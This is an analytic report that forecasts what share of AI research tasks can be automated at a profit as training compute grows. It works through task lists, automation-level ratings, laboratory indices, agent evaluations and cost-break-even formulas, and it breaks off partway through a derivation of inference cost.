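# Forecasting the share of AI research tasks that can be automated profitably as training compute grows

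## Defining what is to be forecast

The profitable share of AI research is the fraction of AI research and development work that an AI system can do acceptably and at a lower full cost than people. Forecasters want to know how this fraction grows as the computation used to train a single system rises from about 10^27 to about 10^30 arithmetic operations. They need a list of the work, a test of cost, a measure of computation, and a curve relating the profitable share to computation. Authors define each of these differently, so two forecasts that look alike often concern different things.

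### The work of a frontier laboratory

AI research tasks are the pieces of work that go into research at a frontier laboratory, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable AI systems of its day. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into four activities. Staff think up ideas and decide which to test. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments across many machines and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which inform the next round of ideas. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides the same work into more than sixty tasks under six headings. (O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs.) These include work that an outsider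 might not think of as research, such as keeping large clusters of chips running.

### Compute and its three uses

Compute, the field's word for computation, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The numbers are large, so people write them as powers of ten. 10^27 is a 1 followed by 27 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, multiplies the number by ten. A training run of 10^30 FLOP is a thousand times the size of a run of 10^27. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, puts the output of one Nvidia H100, a chip that sold for about $30,000, at roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would therefore need about 33,000 of these chips running at full rated speed for a year, and a run of 10^30 FLOP would need about 33 million (own arithmetic).

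Training compute is the computation a developer uses to adjust a model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model performs well. Inference compute is the computation anyone uses to run the finished model. Training is a fixed cost because the developer can copy the parameters to any number of machines, while every use of the model requires more inference compute. Experiment compute is used to try out research ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that before a final run begins, companies pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of competing ideas, and models that never reach the public. The FLOP figure given for a named model excludes all of this. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

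Within limits, a user can buy with inference what the developer did not buy with training. A model that reasons for longer, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can match a model with a larger training run behind it. In *GATE* the size of the equivalent run is

C × k^(1/m)

where C is the size of the actual training run, k is the factor by which the user raises inference compute, and m lies between about 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase in inference has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training. The exchange gives out after a few orders of magnitude. It also costs a hundred times as much per task, which is one reason why a list of what AI can do and a list of what AI can do cheaply come apart.

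Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms by multiplying training compute by the gain from those algorithms since a base year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^28 effective FLOP on a 2020 base.

### Four quantities that people confuse

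Number the AI research tasks i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each a weight wᵢ so that the weights add up to 1. Three shares follow:

- technical share = Σ wᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is 1 if the system can do task i acceptably at any price, and otherwise 0
- profitable share = Σ wᵢaᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is 1 if the system's full cost for the task is lower than people's, and otherwise 0
- observed share = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is 1 if AI is in fact doing the task at a laboratory, by a stated standard, and otherwise 0

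The human-only share is one minus whichever of these is meant. The speed-up is instead the ratio of the speed of research with AI to its speed without AI.

Consider the job of watching a large training run overnight and rescuing it when something breaks. Suppose that an engineer's shift costs the laboratory $1,000, and that an AI agent could do the job equally well for $3,000 in inference and checking (the prices are invented). The task then belongs in the technical share but not in the profitable share. If the agent's bill drops to $300, the task belongs in both. The laboratory may keep the engineer on shift all the same, because nobody wants to give an agent permission to restart an expensive run, and in that case the observed share does not move. Even after the agent takes over the shift, research may go no faster, since the run lasts as long as it did before. Training runs can take three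 months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

By definition, the profitable share cannot exceed the technical share. The observed share can be lower than the profitable share because laboratories leave some savings unclaimed, or higher because they may run AI at a loss to gain time. It also depends heavily on the standard for counting work as automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, but in August completed only 26% of its R&D work with no more than high-level human supervision.

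Davidson also distinguishes tasks that AI could "readily perform" from tasks that it could "readily automate". "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to engineering and workflow, and could make them within a year if they gave them priority. "Automate" adds the condition that enough compute exists to run a copy of the AI for every person who now does the task. The profitable share is closer to "readily perform", because it depends on the cost of a task at prevailing prices and not on whether a laboratory owns enough chips to automate all such tasks at once.

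### The forecast in full

This report forecasts the share of AI research tasks that an AI system could do profitably if it were trained with 10^27, 10^28, 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP, using the algorithms of 2026. The tasks are those that staff at frontier laboratories did in 2026, each weighted by what the laboratories paid people to do it. A task counts if, after at most a year of adapting tools and workflow, the system could do it to the standard laboratories expect of the staff who do it now, and at a lower full cost than theirs, at the prices the laboratories themselves pay.

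Each clause is a choice, and another forecaster could reasonably make it differently.

| Element | A different choice | What happens to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Those of the forecast year, not of 2026 | New human work, such as checking experiments that AI ran, joins the list; the share can fall while AI does more |
| Weights | Hours instead of pay | Routine work by junior staff counts for more, senior judgement for less |
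| Quality | The standard of the very best researchers | The share falls, probably most for choosing what to try next |
| Prices | What outside customers pay for AI | AI labour usually costs more, and marginal tasks drop out |
| Compute | All R&D compute, not the final run alone | The same system sits further along the axis |
| Algorithms | Those of the year of the run | A given number of FLOP yields a better system each year |
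| Adaptation | No time allowed | Only tasks that existing tools already handle count |

The choice of task weights alone can change the automated share considerably. Suppose coding takes up 60% of a laboratory's staff hours but 45% of its payroll. If a system can profitably automate all of the coding and nothing else, the automated share is 60% when weighted by hours and 45% by pay.

A forecasting question stated in raw training compute has no definite answer unless it also specifies the year of the algorithms, and the year matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a run of 10^28 FLOP in 2029 would match a run of between 5 × 10^28 and 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP with 2026 algorithms (own arithmetic). That range is too narrow, because Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency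 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

Freezing the task list at 2026 also has a drawback. AI systems may not need to write each other memos summarising results, as human researchers do, and Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in ways very different from today's research. The share of 2026 tasks automated would then leave out much of the research that mattered. The alternative is to update the list every year, but then shares from different years would not be comparable.

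### Why people want the number

The most common reason is feedback. As AI does more of the research, better AI should arrive sooner and be able to do even more. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the extreme case an intelligence explosion, in which advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. They also list frictions: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, training takes time, and some tasks are hard to automate, which is the friction the human-only share measures.

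Automating a larger share of research tasks does not guarantee an explosion in AI progress, though. Tadepalli models an explosion driven by software alone, with chips and staff held fixed. It requires fast growth in both the share of tasks that AI can do and the research output per unit of inference compute. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulated cases, and output per unit of compute was the weaker of the two factors in 80% of them. Forecasters seem to have similar reservations. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they gave only an 18% chance that six years of progress would happen in two, even assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

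The forecast can also inform safety rules. Companies have to judge whether human review keeps pace with what AI produces, and governments have to decide what laboratories must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want data on automation for these decisions. Where a rule sets its threshold in FLOP, a regulator could also use a curve relating training compute to the share of tasks that can be automated profitably to estimate how much automation is possible before the rule applies.

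Investors have little use for the share of tasks that AI can technically automate, because a task that AI can do only at a loss earns no return. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that, on current trends, frontier training clusters would cost over $100 billion by 2030 and could support runs of about 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* calls spending on this scale potentially justified if AI can automate significant tasks in the economy. AI research is a small part of the economy, but it may well be among the first parts to be automated, because the work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

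### Earlier forecasts

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain as a reference point. Davidson replaced the single threshold with a rising share of automated tasks, and modeled each gain in automation as speeding up later research. *GATE* added the decision to invest, so that spending on compute responds to what automation earns. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) separated coding from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and used measured performance on software tasks instead of the brain as its reference point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reduced the AI Futures model from 33 parameters to 8 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Tadepalli separated the share of tasks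 automated from the output per unit of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) set out the data needed to estimate each step in the process, including data on training compute, little of which has been published since 2024.

None of these works forecasts the profitable share as a function of raw training compute. A brief search of the web and a preprint archive in October 2026 found no other publication that does, though it could have missed one. Davidson comes closest. His best guess was that AI could readily perform 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36, on a 2020 base, with somewhat lower requirements for research and development. His definition includes profitability, but he uses effective rather than raw compute, and his main curve covers the whole economy. His guess is also dated, because both compute and algorithms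 have advanced faster than he expected, as the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* points out.

METR's curve covers AI research and is also plotted against effective compute, but it has no test of cost, and METR describes its starting point, a share of 25% to 50% in January 2026, as an educated guess. *GATE* has a curve for all labour in the economy. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) is a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate prediction). It asked instead how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027.

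## Listing, weighting and rating the tasks

Each of the three shares is a sum over tasks, so the forecaster next lists the tasks, decides how much each one counts, and judges how much of it AI does. Economists who study automation usually take their tasks from O\*NET, the American database of jobs, but its entries are too broad for AI research.

### Why O\*NET is too coarse

The closest O\*NET occupation to a researcher at a frontier laboratory is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI points out that nearly everything an AI engineer does could fit that description, and O\*NET has no more specific task for that work. Nobody could rate such a broad task sensibly, because an AI agent may write all the software for a solution after a person chooses the problem,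 and a single rating would have to cover both. O\*NET predates large language models and covers the whole American economy, so it could hardly describe such a small, new occupation in detail.

Fifteen tasks are also too few to track change, because with equal weights each newly automated task raises the share by almost 7 percentage points. On a list of more than sixty tasks, the increase would be less than 2 points (own arithmetic).

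### Epoch AI's list and its scale

Epoch AI's researchers compiled their list from published work and brainstorming. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), used the list to sort the work of its own agents, and describes the six categories as follows:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
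- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and work from outside
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Each category has inputs and outputs. For "Run", the input might be a benchmark with its supporting software, and the output a set of final results. The categories are divided into subcategories, which are divided into tasks. "Run" has three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping large clusters healthy and well used, and keeping the service stable for users.

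Epoch AI's researchers split a task if it had parts that AI would plausibly take over at very different times. They made finer divisions where a task calls for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will have any. They decided against arranging the list by stage of model development because writing experiment code would have appeared under every stage, and some tasks would have fitted none.

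Epoch AI then rates each task from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below is this report's own illustration of the levels, using the task of monitoring a training run overnight.

| Level | What AI does | Watching a training run overnight |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the charts and restarts the run by hand |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; the way of working stays the same | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
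| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs, and the engineer checks the summary against them |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | An agent investigates a fault on request and drafts a repair; the engineer chooses what to do |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The agent finds the fault and prepares the restart; the engineer approves it |
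| AL5, autonomous | Completes the task with little or no human involvement | The agent restarts the run, and the engineer reads about it in the morning |

An agent at AL4 may be as capable as one at AL5 and lack only permission to act alone. The scale therefore combines what AI can do with what people let it do, so it is better suited to measuring the observed share than the technical share.

The levels are ranks, so averaging them can mislead. A laboratory with every task at AL3 has an average of 3, and so does a laboratory with half its tasks at AL5 and half at AL1. AI does half the work alone in the second laboratory and none of it alone in the first. Reporting the share of work at or above a chosen level is safer.

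Epoch AI's researchers call their ratings quite subjective and suggest that internal benchmarks could replace the ratings. Epoch AI published the list in a newsletter for informal pieces that represent only their authors' views.

### Choosing the weights

The forecaster can count every task equally, or weight tasks by staff hours, pay, or how much each contributes to progress. The table below describes an invented laboratory with one task from each of Epoch AI's categories, and applies different weights to the same ratings.

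| Task | Rating | Equal weights | Hours | Pay | Contribution to progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which ideas to scale up | AL2 | 17% | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Design experiments | AL3 | 17% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Write experiment code | AL4 | 17% | 45% | 28% | 15% |
| Watch training runs | AL4 | 17% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Interpret results | AL3 | 17% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Write up findings | AL4 | 17% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
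| **Share at AL4 or above** | | **50%** | **70%** | **42%** | **25%** |
| **Share at AL3 or above** | | **83%** | **95%** | **80%** | **65%** |

A newspaper could report that AI leads 70% of this laboratory's research or 25% of it, and both figures would be correct.

Equal weights are the easiest to apply but the worst choice, because the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the list split "write experiment code" into five tasks, all at AL4, the equally weighted share at AL4 would rise from 50% to 70% (own arithmetic). Weighting by hours avoids this problem, since the five parts together take as long as the whole task.

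Pay suits a question about profit, because staff pay is what an AI system has to undercut. If hᵢ is the fraction of staff hours that go to task i, and rᵢ is the hourly pay of the people who do it divided by the laboratory's average hourly pay, then

wᵢ = hᵢ × rᵢ

In the table, rᵢ is 4 for choosing which ideas to scale up and about 0.6 for writing code. The formula also converts a published share from hours to pay. If AI leads 26% of the work by hours, it leads 21% by pay when the people who used to do that work themselves earned 80% of the average, and 31% when they earned 120% (own arithmetic).

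A task's contribution to progress is the weight that matters most to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, but it is also the hardest to measure. One could define it as the percentage by which research output would fall if the laboratory did 1% less of the task. This weight changes as AI takes over other tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks. The weight of choosing what to scale up could then rise from 35% to 60%, even if people still did that task the same way.

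Weighting tasks has changed results in real data too. In its economic research, Anthropic first measured how many of an occupation's tasks AI covers. It then adjusted that measure for how often workers do each task, how long it takes, and how often Anthropic's AI model, Claude, succeeds at it. After the adjustment, the measured effect of AI was much larger for data entry keyers and radiologists, and smaller for software developers.

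### Tasks that vanish, appear or split

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. OpenAI links the decline to coding agents, which its staff describe as very good at such troubleshooting. On a fixed list of 2026 tasks, troubleshooting should keep its old weight and count as automated, since agents now do it. The same rule can cover work that AI makes unnecessary, such as writing a memo to another researcher, because the laboratory no longer pays a person to do it. Deleting memo-writing from the list would raise the weight of every other task.

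Weights based on staff time also need care, because a laboratory that keeps updating them could report a flat share of AI-led work while AI takes over more and more. Suppose that coding takes 60 of every 100 staff hours, that agents then reach AL4 on all of it, and that engineers now spend 15 hours supervising them. With the old weights, AI leads 60% of the work. If the laboratory recalculates the weights from the 55 hours that people still work, coding's weight falls to 27%, and the share at AL4 appears to be the same (own arithmetic).

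Automation also creates new work. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint once Claude was generating more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A fixed task list omits this extra reviewing, which makes automation look more profitable than it is, so the forecaster should include it in the cost of using an agent for the coding task. Some new work is work that people would not have done without AI. In an August 2025 staff survey, described in The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, this made up 27% of the work that Anthropic's engineers did with Claude. Such work may speed up research, but it replaces nobody and should not raise the share.

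When AI takes over part of a task, the remainder often becomes a task of its own. For example, an analyst might list coding as one task with a weight of 10% and a rating of AL4, and later split it into writing code (8%, AL5) and reviewing code (2%, AL1). The share at AL4 or above then falls from 10% to 8%, and the share at AL5 rises from 0% to 8%, although nobody at the laboratory has changed what they do (own arithmetic). Anyone comparing two years should therefore divide the tasks the same way in both, and re-rate the earlier year if a task has split.

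### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's scale to Anthropic's own research. The index covers 378 task categories and weights them by staff time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the evidence comes from internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude made most of the ratings.

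Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that Claude was at AL3 or above on more than 90% of the work in August, including the 26% it led, and at AL5 on none of it. At least 64% of the work was therefore at exactly AL3 (own arithmetic). The observed share of work automated at Anthropic in August was more than 90%, 26% or zero, depending on whether the standard is AL3, Claude leading the work, or AL5.

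At AL4 a person still supervises the work, corrects its course and approves the result, so the 26% is not the share of Anthropic's research labour that AI has replaced. AL4 on 26% of the work frees about 21% of staff time if this oversight takes a fifth of the time the task used to take, and 13% if it takes half (own arithmetic).

An AL4 rating doesn't show that automating a task is profitable either, because the scale doesn't include the cost of the agents, and Anthropic may be running some of them at a loss to gain time.

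The absence of AL5 ratings is weaker evidence of limited AI capability than it seems. According to Mint, an AI system must identify a problem, determine what needs doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person, to reach AL5. A laboratory that requires human approval for every deployment will therefore never record AL5 on such work, however capable its systems become.

The share of work at or above a level can jump when many tasks sit just below that level, because a modest improvement moves them all past it. This may have happened between February and August. With 64% of the work now at AL3, it could happen again, but only if much of that work is close to AL4, which whole-number ratings cannot show. A straight line through the two figures, rising about 4 points a month, would reach 100% in early 2028 (own arithmetic), but there is little reason to trust that projection.

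### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI reported in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

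An intern of this kind still needs a lot of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how well its agents did on tasks that researchers had given them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but on tasks of four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successes. If agents succeeded on a hypothetical 80% of these tasks, they would have succeeded without help on fewer than 40%. These tasks are also much shorter than a few days, and OpenAI finds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

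The results come from tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A researcher who expects an agent to fail at a task will probably do it herself, so the success rate over all AI research tasks is likely lower. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and these may well include much of the open-ended work. In Epoch AI's terms, the intern looks like AL4 on some well-defined tasks and AL3 on many others.

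OpenAI also reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats this figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace. It doesn't imply that agents do 76% (3.1/4.1) of the work, because agent time includes failed attempts and several agents working on parts of one problem, and an hour of agent time may not produce the same amount as an hour of a person's time. Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time has the same limitation.

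### Two research questions given to agents

Both companies measured work that their staff had already divided into pieces. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research questions instead. They had an agent work on the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

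They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the character of the data given to a model built for tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. The agents did better than most of the team expected. In a survey before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

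The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the data and experiments were poorly motivated and the prose was impenetrable, though they found a few minor results interesting. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, but dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

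The agents sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but kept the same approach.

The evidence is limited, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers may have been biased, since they knew that AI had written the submissions and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. But bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores. The team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably does not explain the result. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some. A laboratory might also accept rougher work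 than a conference does, since colleagues can ask questions about an unclear report.

The forecast's biggest gap is in the weights. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score. Failing at all open-ended questions would lower the technical share by 10 points if they take up 10% of a laboratory's payroll, and by 40 points if they take up 40%.

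### Which tasks lag

AI seems to lag mainly on tasks that can't be scored quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research, and AI is clearly further along with engineering, but this division is too simple. Kirgis and colleagues list several evaluations in which agents beat human experts at work that most people would call research, such as finding better ways to train a small language model or using weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In each case a computer could score every attempt, so the agents could try many variations and keep what worked.

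Deciding what to work on is the clearest example of a task where automation lags. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. When it sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction in both January and August, while code, technical help and the monitoring of runs all grew. These figures somewhat exaggerate the lag, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. An agent could need one page to set a laboratory's priorities and thousands of pages to write the code.

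Agents also have trouble recognising that a line of work has failed. They tend to misjudge how much evidence a claim needs, and how much time and money they have left. These judgements take up few of the hours in a research job, but mistakes in them can waste all the other work. Coding benchmarks would not reveal these weaknesses.

Language models may lag more at writing up results than one would expect. The human reviewers complained that they could not tell what mattered in the agents' papers. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, while the human authors' version had 15.

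*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) cites some evidence on the other side, an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Picking the better of two ideas is much easier than finding a good one, but it is part of research taste, and it can be scored after the fact. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI can judge research reliably, developers could use its judgements to train better AI researchers, and the gap might close quickly. Their experiment with AI reviewers cannot show whether the judgements were reliable, because both papers they reviewed were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

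### Errors and checks

Anthropic and OpenAI each rated their own work, using AI models as judges. Either company might prefer a high figure, to impress investors, or a low one, to reassure regulators. A model might overrate its own output, or count an engineer's cheerful Slack message as proof that the task was complete.

Even an unbiased rater can distort the result. Suppose that AI leads 20% of the work and collaborates on 70%, and that the rater mistakes a tenth of the work at each level for the other. The rater then moves 2 points of work down and 7 points up, and reports that AI leads 25% (own arithmetic). This estimate is too high because AI collaborates on more of the work than it leads.

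An outsider needs the full list of tasks, with their weights and ratings, to detect such errors, convert hours into pay, or tell whether two laboratories differ in how much they have automated or only in how they divide the work. Epoch AI's list is public and could serve as a common standard, but people outside the frontier laboratories wrote it and may have missed tasks that insiders do every day.

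All these lists probably overrepresent tasks that are easy to observe. Code comes with a record of who wrote it and when, but a researcher's decision over lunch to abandon a project may go unrecorded, so an index built from internal documents will omit it or give it too little weight. Chan and colleagues find the same bias in benchmarks, which mainly cover software engineering and barely test the choice of research ideas. Since AI also does best on the tasks that are easy to observe, the estimated share of automatable tasks comes out too high.

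Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for following the automation of AI research and its effects. Several of them could test a list of rated tasks:

| Metric | What it could show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of AI alone, people alone, and people with AI | Whether people still improve the result on tasks rated AL4 | Skilled participants are expensive, and results depend on which people and tasks the trial includes |
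| Automatic records of how researchers spend their time | Hours for the weights, including hours of supervision | The software does not yet exist in suitable form, and staff may object to it |
| Rate of defects in AI-made code and analysis, by level of human review | Whether the work is acceptable without the review | The laboratory has to label and trace each piece of work |
| List of actions that AI may take without approval | Whether lack of permission or lack of skill keeps a task below AL5 | Permissions differ between teams and change often |
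| Survey of how staff use AI in major decisions | Whether AI is moving into the choice of research priorities | Staff report on themselves |
| Number of researchers, and compute as a share of R&D spending | Whether the laboratory is replacing people with machines | Both also change when a laboratory grows or buys chips for larger training runs |

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because no single one is enough. If an index showed AI leading half of the work while researchers still spent as many hours on that work as before, either the ratings would be wrong or supervision would be taking as much time as the AI saved. Chan and colleagues also suggest that laboratories could report commercially sensitive data confidentially to governments, which might publish totals for the industry. Outsiders can already estimate the number of researchers and the uses of compute from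 public sources.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. The evaluators could draw a random sample of the 378 categories and rate them from the records Claude used, without seeing Claude's ratings. They could then interview the staff who do the work to see how often the records had led both them and Claude to a wrong rating.

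## Testing whether a task can be automated at a profit

Epoch AI's ratings and Anthropic's index record how much of a task AI does, but not what that costs. To estimate the share of tasks that can be automated profitably, a forecaster has to compare what the laboratory pays for each task if an agent tries it first with what it pays if a person does the work from the start.

### One attempt, with a person to fall back on

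Suppose that an agent tries a task once and a person reviews the result. If the result is no good, a person does the task from scratch. Let

- H be the cost of having a person do the task
- c be the cost of inference for one attempt
- v be the cost of reviewing one attempt
- s be the probability that the attempt succeeds

The laboratory pays c and v every time, but it pays H only when the attempt fails. Its expected cost is therefore c + v + (1 − s)H, which is less than H when

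c + v < sH

Automation pays when inference and review together cost less than the success probability times the human cost of the task.

In an example with invented prices, a task takes a researcher eight hours at $300 an hour, or $2,400. The agent uses $200 of inference, and an hour of review costs $300.

| Success rate | Inference and review | Expected cost of the human fallback | Total | Compared with $2,400 |
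|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | $1,200 | $1,700 | Saves $700 |
| 20% | $500 | $1,920 | $2,420 | Loses $20 |

The break-even success rate is 500/2,400, or about 21%. Free inference would lower it only to 12.5%, because someone would still have to review the work. Halving the review time would lower it almost as much, to about 15% (own arithmetic).

A task can pass this test even if people still do most of it. At a 50% success rate, the laboratory's spending on people falls from $2,400 to $1,500, with $300 for review and $1,200 to redo the attempts that fail, so only 38% of the human labour is saved (own arithmetic). A forecaster who counts the whole task as automated will overstate how much labour AI replaces. It is better to split the task into the cases the agent handles and those it doesn't or, if that is impossible, to credit only a fraction s of the task's weight.

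Counting failures makes a large difference. Anthropic had estimated that broad adoption of AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in US labour productivity. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after measuring how often Claude succeeds, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for tasks that AI can't speed up.

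### Retries, missed errors and set-up costs

An agent that fails can try again. Suppose that it may try up to n times, that a person reviews each attempt, and that every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. The probability that all n attempts fail is f = (1 − s)ⁿ, and the expected number of attempts is (1 − f)/s. The expected cost is then

(c + v)(1 − f)/s + fH

This is less than H when c + v < sH, the same condition as for a single attempt. Retries therefore increase the gain on a profitable task but can't make an unprofitable one profitable. Allowing up to three attempts instead of one lowers the expected cost of the eight-hour task from $1,700 to $1,175 at a 50% success rate, but raises it from $2,420 to $2,449 at 20% (own arithmetic).

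Real attempts are rarely independent, since an agent that misunderstood a problem once will probably misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on half of all such tasks and never on the other half. A second attempt after a failure then wastes $500. The laboratory should stop retrying once the chance of success, given the failures so far, drops below the break-even rate.

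Automatic checks help much more than retries alone. Suppose a free test catches every bad attempt, so a person reviews only an attempt that passes. With up to five tries at a 20% success rate, the expected cost is about $1,660, and automating the task saves $740 instead of losing $20 (own arithmetic). This is one reason AI makes the most progress on work that a computer can score.

Reviewers also miss things. Let q be the probability that an attempt is bad and the reviewer accepts it anyway, and let E be the cost of such an error, including the cost of redoing the work. Let F be the fixed cost of preparing a task for agents, such as writing tests and connecting tools, and M the number of times the task will come up. The full condition is

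c + v + qE + F/M < (s + q)H

People make undetected errors too, so H should include the expected cost of theirs.

At a 50% success rate and with q at 5%, the eight-hour task stops being profitable once an undetected error costs more than $16,400. One faulty setting can cost a laboratory more than that by spoiling a large experiment. If the error would waste $100,000 of compute, q has to stay below about 0.7% for the task to be profitable (own arithmetic). A task can therefore fail the test even if an agent usually gets it right.

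Because of set-up costs, automation is more likely to be profitable for tasks that are repeated often. If automating a task costs $70,000 to set up and saves $700 each time, it breaks even after 100 repetitions. A nightly job reaches that point in a little over three months, but an analysis that the laboratory needs only once never does.

### Price per token and the size of the training run

The inference cost c depends on how many tokens an agent uses and on the cost per token. The cost per token tends to rise with the size of the training run, because larger runs usually produce larger models.

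This is easiest to see for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data. With N parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, training compute is

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

so that N = √(C/120). Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. As Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also assume, inference compute then grows roughly with the square root of training compute. Going from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP therefore multiplies it by √1,000, or about 32.

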